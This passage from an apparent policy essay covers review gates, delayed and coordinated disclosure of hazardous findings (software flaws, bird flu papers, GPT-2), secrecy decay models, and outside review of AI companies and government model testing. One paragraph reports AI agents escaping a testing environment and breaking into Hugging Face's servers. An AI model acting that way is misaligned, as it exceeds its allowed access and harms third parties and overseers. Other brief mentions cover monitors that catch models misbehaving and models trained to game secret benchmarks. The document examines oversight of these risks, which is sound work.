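Real gates are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose the shared test cannot detect 20 per cent of hazards. To catch 70 per cent of all hazards, each gate must catch 87.5 per cent of the detectable ones. If the gates are otherwise independent, four of them catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.125⁴), or just under 80 per cent, and adding more gates of the same kind cannot raise the total above 80 per cent. Replacing one of the four with a gate that uses a different test, and catches 70 per cent of every kind of hazard, raises the total to about 94 per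 cent.

The US biological policy has four layers of review for the riskiest proposals: the researcher, the institution's committee, the funding agency and the national board. They are not fully independent, because the board relies heavily on a risk assessment that the researcher and the committee wrote together. If both overlooked a danger, the later reviewers might have no reason to look for it. The policy partly addresses this by letting intelligence and law-enforcement agencies give the board their own information.

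Gates can also all miss the same risk because each examines only one part of a system. *Toward relational biosecurity* warns that a system may comply with the rules at every step and still be unsafe as a whole. One team might build a model that designs proteins while another builds an agent that orders laboratory supplies. Each project could pass its own review without anyone considering what the two systems could do together.

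Independent gates stop more harmless work. If each of four gates wrongly halts 10 per cent of the safe projects that reach it, together they halt about 34 per cent. A funder can limit the damage by letting stopped teams appeal, or by requiring every gate only for the most dangerous work.

### When the hazard appears only with the result

One objection even to well-designed gates is that researchers often can't see a hazard until they have the result. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said that the risks of many advances become apparent only once the technology is in use, and gave the example of people using 3D printers to make guns. At the same workshop, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said that publication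 was "way too late in the process" to try to stop dangerous work.

One option is to place gates before increases in scale. AI developers choose how much computing power to use, which tools to give an agent and how many people may have access, so they can test a small version before building a larger one. Smaller steps give them more chances to notice a change. With a gate before every doubling of computing power, developers would check a project four times before it had grown tenfold, compared with once if they placed a gate only before every tenfold increase.

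Small-scale tests don't predict everything. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but overall strength differs from a particular dangerous skill. Pachocki expects the next range of perplexity scores to bring transformative capabilities but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

When nobody knows what a larger model will be able to do, the decision to train it can depend on the safeguards instead of the hazard. Before the training run, reviewers can check whether outsiders can steal the model and whether monitors catch it misbehaving in tests. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining while it improved security follows this logic.

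Review points before a project is scaled up are less useful when the danger comes from a single discovery. An AI agent may find a serious software flaw within hours, when there is no larger run to postpone. The team can still require review before further steps, such as turning the flaw into a working attack or testing it on other systems, but it already has information that an attacker would want.

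## Delaying or limiting what is published

Researchers who already hold information that an attacker would want must decide what to withhold, from whom, and until when. Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. The team could withhold any of four things:

- **Existence:** the fact that someone has found a flaw in this program.
- **Result:** what an intruder could do with it, such as read patients' records.
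- **Method:** how to trigger the flaw, or how the agent found it.
- **Data:** the attack code and the agent's logs.

Different people need different items. The software's maker needs the method at once, while hospitals mainly need to know that an urgent update is coming. Other researchers might want the logs to check how often the agent succeeds.

Teams often withhold only the method, because that is what someone trying to copy the work lacks. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group built a crude laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it had planned.

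A delay can end on a fixed date, end when a condition is met, or be open-ended. A fixed date requires no judgment to apply, but the danger may remain after it passes. A condition, such as a completed repair, follows the danger more closely, but someone has to judge whether the repair is complete, and a slow repair can delay publication for years. An open-ended hold suits a hazard that nobody yet understands, but with no due date, nobody can show that the team is late.

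### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security has the most practised system for delaying publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides it into six steps:

1. **Discovery:** a researcher finds a flaw.
2. **Reporting:** the researcher privately tells the software's maker, or a coordinator if necessary.
3. **Validation:** an analyst checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against others.
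4. **Remediation:** developers write and test a repair, usually a software patch.
5. **Public awareness:** the public learns of the flaw and the repair.
6. **Deployment:** users install the repair.

Users are still exposed between the last two steps, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes.

The usual deadline for the whole process is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws, adopted it after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the date. Project Zero (2019) reports that many repairs took over six months and some never came. The team now publishes the details at the deadline even if the maker has not repaired the flaw. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of them in time. The team had no comparison group, but one maker responded 40 per cent faster over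 seven years.

Project Zero defended publishing unrepaired flaws by arguing that a report usually covers only one of the several flaws an attack needs, so anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have managed without the report. That argument is weaker now that AI can build much of the attack.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to help companies that build on other firms' components. A chip company may fix its driver months before phone makers pass the fix on to customers, and with early notice, the phone makers know to ask for it. The team was still updating its public table in November 2026 (Project Zero, *Reporting Transparency*).

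Early notice that a flaw exists is fairly safe for ordinary software because everybody already assumes that complex programs have flaws. It reveals much more when the existence of a weakness is a surprise, as with the encryption findings of December 2026.

### Reporting dangerous AI capabilities

The owner of a piece of software can usually repair a flaw in it, but a dangerous AI capability may threaten thousands of organisations at once. After interviewing 66 experts, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the security procedure to this problem in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Under their proposal, developers, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send evidence of a worrying capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would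 sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, such as agencies that protect the power grid, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order.

In their worked example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve little.

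This is a favourable case, because the same capability serves defence and the defenders get a year. The plan works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues also found that existing arrangements set no deadlines for reporting, and that companies feared government leaks of their trade secrets. A tester who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might be prosecuted for receiving them.

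Outsiders who find a problem may have no way to report it to the company. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws.

The US government has since taken up parts of the idea. A 2026 executive order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury, due around 2 July, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). IAPS had proposed a broader scope that also included biology and loss of control over AI. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a government centre test their models before release. Officials can therefore now find some capabilities for themselves.

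### Tiers for biological test results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about tests of what models can do in biology by audience, much as Navaie's disclosure ladder does for alignment research.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations; usually the models tested and some example tasks |
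| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threats considered, detailed methods and analysis, and general ways of strengthening the model |
| People responsible for containing the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data and private test sets |

The disclosure tier can change with the result. For example, testers should normally name the model, but not if they have found a weakness in it that would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. This flexibility is sensible for any one report, but it distorts the public record because reassuring results appear in more detail than alarming ones. Once readers expect reports to name the model, omitting the name can also suggest that testers found something dangerous.

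Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers need the detail to check such a claim, and an honest negative result is less useful to an attacker than a positive one. The Forum suggests that testers may, but need not, disclose a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a preset period, such as 12 months.

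### The bird flu papers

The tiers depend on sharing details with trusted people and nobody else. US officials tried to arrange this for two bird flu papers and failed.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin independently made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects humans but had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised the journals to print the general conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would devise a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

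No workable system emerged for sharing the withheld parts with those who needed them. Somebody would have had to decide quickly, across many countries, who had a legitimate need, because health officials wanted to check local poultry for the same mutations. US export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so sending the withheld parts abroad might have required licences. Freedom-of-information requests might have forced agencies to release their copies. Leaks would have been hard to prevent with enough recipients for the system to be useful. In any case, Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta that September.

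In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them immediately. The US board reversed its advice on 30 March after reading revised versions, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

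The reversal came partly because the revised text made clear that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, which made the work look less dangerous. The lack of a channel for sharing the details selectively was also a reason, since redaction would have kept them from the people tracking the virus as well as from attackers.

### From GPT-2 to restricted models

AI developers began to experiment with limited release in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive material. It published a paper on the method but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no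 strong evidence of misuse.

That result is hard to interpret, because the delay might have prevented harm or there might have been little harm to prevent. OpenAI also didn't control the timing for long, because in August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Companies later became warier of publishing papers as well. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested in an interview that AI's habit of open publication might have to end, and Anthropic said it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues cite both as signs of a change in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.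 The reported motive was largely commercial, so we can learn little from the embargo about how to handle dangerous results.

Since then, developers have also restricted findings from their strongest models. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding software flaws. Anthropic later let them share their findings with outsiders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Regulators had privately pressed for this because most financial supervisors were outside the programme.

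### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a result protects people only until an attacker learns it some other way. A simple model treats any rediscovery as the end of the secret. Suppose that others rediscover the result at an average rate of λ times a year, with the same risk every day. Divide a period of T years into n short intervals. The chance of no rediscovery in one interval is about 1 − λT/n, so the chance of none in the whole period is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

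P(still secret) = exp(−λT).

If λ is 2, the chance that the result stays secret for six months is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent.

| Rediscoveries a year (λ) | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 85% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 12 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

In the model, lengthening a delay also has diminishing returns. If a team plans to withhold a result for T years, the result stays secret for an average of (1 − exp(−λT))/λ years. At λ = 2, a six-month hold gives an average of 3.8 months of secrecy, a one-year hold gives 5.2, and a permanent hold gives only 6. The drawbacks don't level off in the same way, because other scientists can't check the work and most defenders can't prepare for the danger for as long as the hold lasts.

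If rediscovery happens at a constant rate of λ per year and a repair takes R years, the chance that the repair comes first is exp(−λR). Halving the repair time therefore helps as much as halving the rate of rediscovery, and is usually easier to arrange.

People rarely know λ. Older studies of software flaws suggest low values. Defense Daily reported that RAND researchers examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept private, and found that they stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. If all of those flaws had eventually been rediscovered, λ would be about 0.14, and a 90-day delay would be nearly safe. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that other people had rediscovered 12.7 per cent of the flaws in its data, with a range from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android phones. For those two products, over 60 per cent of rediscoveries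 came within a month of the original disclosure. The risk therefore changes over time, contrary to the model's assumption, and a short delay may be less safe than the formula implies.

A new kind of result may have only one precedent or none. Gokaslan and Cohen matched GPT-2's size after about six months, which would suggest a λ of about 2, but the 95 per cent confidence interval from that one observation runs from about 0.05 to 7. Criminals and spies also don't announce their rediscoveries, so counts of known rediscoveries miss the ones that matter most.

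AI has pushed λ up for software flaws, because many people now run similar models on the same code. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles security reports for the Linux operating system, said that duplicate reports, once unheard of, now came daily (quoted in Willison, 2026). That spring, a researcher agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that distributors could prepare their patches together, but others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours, according to The Decoder. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports, wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that he was tempted to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws. Linux's maintainers now require people to report such flaws publicly (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux...*).

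Others have kept the delay but shortened it. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it, and no longer allows users an extra 30 days to install a patch. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can use AI to turn a patch into an attack almost at once. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero is moving gradually because makers warned that an impossible deadline might lead some of them to stop trying. It has also stopped basing the publication date on when a patch is finished, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year and can't negotiate over each one.

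Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported from January 2027. The company will still agree to longer periods for systems that nobody can repair that fast, such as critical infrastructure.

### When a delay becomes permanent

Critics of delayed disclosure fear that temporary secrecy will become permanent. Researchers may be blamed for harm that follows the release of a dangerous result, but they are seldom blamed for withholding one. Wasil and colleagues point out that a team can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but a team can repeat it every year and so delay publication indefinitely.

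A disclosure policy can make release the default, so that publication goes ahead on a set date unless somebody stops it. It can also require anyone who wants an extension to justify it and name a new date. Google's Project Zero did both. By July 2025 it had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines, and it lists every extension publicly. The longest case, at 216 days, was Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress. For longer changes in difficult cases, the company promises to give its reasons only "as appropriate", which is a much weaker duty.

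Default disclosure dates can still slip. On its public dashboard, Anthropic lists a hash of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, without revealing the contents. The listed dates come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the hashes, so they are weaker evidence than a dated seal in an outside registry. But outsiders can still use the list to track delays, and a few weeks after it appeared, the security firm VulnCheck counted 10 findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still secret. In November 2026 the company acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. It probably hesitated because few of the flaws had known patches. Of the 5,087 it had reported by then, it knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent.

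Automatic release would be reckless for a method of making a virus more dangerous, because no later fix is expected to make publication safe. The team could instead disclose on the set date that the work exists and what it generally found, and withhold the method only if someone renewed the restriction. That person would need to see the method and have no stake in keeping it secret, because the duty to justify extensions is a formality if the team approves its own. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would at least preserve them for a later decision.

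## Outside review of work the public cannot see

A reviewer who can see a secret method but has no stake in keeping it secret is hard to find, because whoever holds the secret usually decides who sees it. Companies and governments often call their reviewers independent. Five questions help to test that:

1. **Who picks the reviewers?** A team that picks its own can pass over anyone who has caused trouble before.
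2. **Who pays them?** Reviewers may depend on the team for money, or for something else they need, such as an invitation to come back.
3. **What may they see?** People who read only a finished report can find holes in its argument, but they can't tell what the team left out.
4. **May they publish dissent?** If the team can block a critical review, readers learn little from the absence of criticism.
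5. **Must anyone act on their findings?** A review that everybody may ignore is only advice.

The table gives short answers for four arrangements: the checks that two US nuclear weapons laboratories make on each other; JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government on secret matters; METR's study of Anthropic; and the US government's testing of advanced AI models.

| | Nuclear laboratories | JASON | METR at Anthropic | Government testing |
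|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | The government and the laboratories | JASON picks its members; an agency picks the question | Anthropic | The president, by naming the agencies |
| Who pays them? | The government, which also pays for the weapons | The agency that asks the question | Not Anthropic, though it gave METR free use of its models | The government |
| What may they see? | Designs, computer codes and test data | Secret material that bears on the question | Internal data and staff, by agreement | Models that developers volunteer |
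| May they publish dissent? | Only to cleared officials | Only if the agency releases the report | Yes, minus what Anthropic redacts | Officials share results "as appropriate" |
| Must anyone act? | Officials must pass on the directors' reports | No | No stated duty | No; developers need not take part |

In all four, somebody invited or appointed the reviewers. Researchers who test models without an invitation have had less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman et al., 2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outsiders who tested models in good faith. Companies could suspend their accounts or threaten legal action. The brief recommends a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish such testing, which software companies often give to people who look for security flaws. A safe harbor would let researchers test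 models without being chosen by the company, but those with ordinary accounts still couldn't see unreleased models or internal data.

### Review inside classified science

Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives in US weapons. The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a rival. Designers can't publish a warhead's details for outsiders to check, so scientists at the other laboratory check them instead. These scientists have the clearances, codes and data to redo a calculation themselves, and they take some professional pride in finding their rival's mistakes.

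These checks became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests and could no longer settle disagreements about an ageing warhead by detonating one. Each year the laboratories' directors report to the secretaries of energy and defence on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. By law the secretaries must forward those reports to the president unchanged, so no official can soften a director's doubts, even though the public may never read them.

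A National Academies committee was broadly favourable about these reviews in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). It was more concerned that the laboratories now seldom competed to design a complete weapon, and it recommended competitions that would go from a new concept to a prototype without a nuclear test. Reviewers who have never designed a complete weapon are less likely to notice what is missing from another team's design.

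AI companies would find this system hard to copy. One government owns both laboratories, so Livermore gains no commercial advantage from reading Los Alamos's files. OpenAI staff who reviewed Anthropic's training methods could hardly forget them afterwards. Common ownership is also the system's weak point, because both laboratories depend on the same budget and neither gains from concluding that the whole enterprise is a mistake.

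JASON is further removed from the work. Since 1960 its members, mostly university scientists with clearances, have spent part of the summer on technical questions from government agencies. They keep their university posts, so losing a sponsor doesn't end their careers. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research on plutonium and concluded that the cores of most US weapon types would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier official estimates of about 45 to 60 years. The government released a short unclassified summary, which let members of Congress ask how urgently the country needed to make new cores.

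Sponsors can still put pressure on the group through its funding. In 2002 DARPA, then JASON's main sponsor, wanted it to admit three people whom DARPA had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it. Another Pentagon office took over the contract, and when the Pentagon let it lapse in 2019, the agency that runs the nuclear laboratories stepped in to fund the group. JASON was able to refuse DARPA and keep working because more than one part of the government wanted its advice.

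### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is among the deepest outside reviews of an AI company so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October 2026, and did the work of two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews, examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, and saw the company's forecasts for a future model.

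METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

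METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2. Readers can't check this estimate because it relies heavily on material that Anthropic redacted.

The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR disclosed them in a notice at the top of the assessment, which gave Anthropic's stated reason that the material could help other developers. It also added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of information are missing, but they must take METR's word for what the redacted material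 contains.

An outsider who can read both the public and private versions of a document can compare them. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers a different impression than the private report did.

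METR's terms have varied a good deal between reviews. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR publicly called the evidence inadequate but agreed, partly because of later evidence, that the risk was very low. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". When Anthropic prepared to correct the report, METR published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the original.

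When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. By November, METR at least had the right to disclose any cuts.

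METR took no money from Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. But METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access later if it criticised redactions. Partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a reviewer with a firm right of access could have insisted on completing the check.

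Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already questioned this kind of review in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and that companies don't yet make the structured claims an auditor could verify. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would accept the redactions if that was the only way to get a report, but wanted Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A committee with subpoena power could choose what to see without the company's consent, though it would then have to keep the secrets itself.

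### Government tests that nobody outside may see

METR's readers at least know whom they are trusting and roughly what information is missing, but they know much less about the US government's reviews of frontier models.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Besides the clearinghouse for software flaws, he ordered a system for testing what new models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence:

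1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks and a threshold for dangerous skill.
2. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
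5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Developers can decline at any stage, because the order creates no licence or permit for releasing a model.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published its questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and the pass mark would mean little. Realistic tests may also draw on network flaws that the government has not yet repaired, or on what it knows about foreign hackers. Unlike NSA staff, an outside group like METR usually can't use such material.

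That argument is much weaker for the rules around the tests. A policy memo on the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA helps to write the standard and then decides which models meet it. If the agency mistakenly delays a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through, no outside expert can catch the error. The memo also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. Officials could give valuable early access to a powerful model to firms they already know, while a small water company that needs it goes without.

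The memo proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work. They would test each model and report whether it is above the threshold, below it or if the result is undetermined, but the NSA director would still decide. The first year would cost an estimated $30 million to $75 million. The centres take no money from AI developers, so they would be independent of the companies, but they would be much less independent of the government because agencies carrying out the order fund them. They might catch a faulty test, but they are not well placed to tell the public if the Pentagon misuses a sound test.

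The government has not published the framework it agreed with the companies either. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or even see who helped shape the framework. The participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, know the details. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the system a "de facto" licensing scheme and asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

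Officials could answer all three of Conner's questions without revealing any test items. They could also publish how many models they have assessed and designated, and how a developer can appeal. Unlike withholding the benchmarks, which protects the tests, withholding the rules mainly protects the people who apply them.

### What reviewers learn from staff

Even reviewers with good formal access depend on employees to tell them where to look. They can't ask for a log they don't know exists, and interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to talk.

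In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of the violations.

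The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers warned in the letter that the way the company had talked about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly.

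Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to a reviewer and still share something the rules forbid. Outsiders can't decide between them without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, an employee with an awkward result now has a reason to keep it from METR or to ask a lawyer before mentioning it, and METR might not know what it had missed.

A company can reduce this problem by agreeing with the reviewers in writing, before a review starts, on what staff may tell them. A generous rule makes sense because reviewers have usually promised confidentiality, and telling them is much less risky than telling the public. The company could also promise to inform the reviewers whenever it disciplines someone over contact with them. It could still punish real leaks, but it couldn't cut off a source without the reviewers knowing.

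OpenAI has since widened outside access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. That level of access would make evaluators less dependent on what individual employees choose to tell them.

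### Reviewers who come to think like insiders

Some people also distrust all of these arrangements because they think reviewers with clearances or company passes eventually stop asking the questions an outsider would ask. These reviewers spend months among the people they are reviewing. They learn the same jargon, worry about the same rivals, and may hope to join them one day.

Outside reviewers can have conflicts of interest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in the company's offices on its equipment. During the study, one team member disclosed job talks with Anthropic that had led to an offer, which the person declined. METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but few people can assess a frontier model, and the companies are hiring from that small group.

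Reviewers don't always agree with the institutions they are close to, however. In 1966 a group of scientists that included many JASON members studied secret data on the American bombing of North Vietnam. They bluntly concluded that it had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South, which the Pentagon did not want to hear. They then proposed replacing the bombing with a barrier of electronic sensors, but never seriously questioned the war itself. The bombing continued for another two years.

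Cleared reviewers can be good judges of whether a claim is true and still share their hosts' view of what is worth doing. METR's staff can tell the public whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, but whether any company should be doubling it is a question for people outside both organizations. They can debate it using METR's conclusion, even if they never see the algorithms.

A sponsor can make shared blind spots less likely in the factual part of the job. It can replace some of the reviewers each time, though newcomers need weeks to learn the systems. It can give the same evidence to a second team and compare the answers before the teams talk, much as the nuclear laboratories do. It can also let the company's critics nominate one member who can keep a secret. Before they arrive, the reviewers can register what evidence would lead them to call a claim unsupported, so that there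 is a record of the change if they relax that standard after three months in the office.

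## One project followed through all four controls, and what it asks of researchers

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 come closest to combining registration, milestone gates, delayed disclosure and outside review in one procedure. In June, Scher catalogued ways for governments to check compliance with an international halt on frontier AI research. In July, Navaie, of Lancaster University, published a code for research on AI safety and alignment. The two proposals use similar tools for nearly opposite aims. Navaie wants researchers to publish safety claims that others can check, while Scher wants to prevent certain research.

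### Navaie's code for safety research

The code has eight principles. Researchers should:

1. register their hypotheses and release their code, data and models, unless a documented hazard prevents it;
2. report every result, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest;
3. claim no more than the evidence supports;
4. have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim;
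5. keep permanent, versioned copies of data and models;
6. make hostile testing a routine part of review, and publish what the critics find;
7. keep a running list of what they don't know;
8. label speculation as speculation.

The code's scoring guide describes the eighth principle differently, as stating which decisions a result can support. The code requires more when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, but a claim that helps to justify releasing a model or making a government decision must normally meet all eight principles.

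A four-level "disclosure ladder" sets out what a team may hold back.

| Level | What the team releases |
|---|---|
| 0: Public | Code, data, test methods and overall results |
| 1: Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, attack details or the model itself; the team logs its reasons |
| 2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms |
| 3: Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now; the material once the risk falls or safeguards exist |

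The levels can overlap, since a team can show reviewers its material at level 2 while everyone else waits at level 3. Navaie compares the idea to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not their manufacturing methods.

A committee has to approve each restriction. It must include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. They must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. Omitting any of these five items is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members then sign a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering. Anyone can contest the decision, which sends it to a second committee. At least half of that committee's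 members must have taken no part in the first decision.

Whoever wants secrecy must therefore justify it. However, the lead researcher holds one of three seats, and a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary. Important safety claims still need a named outsider. The appeal lets people challenge a restriction but not a decision to release too much.

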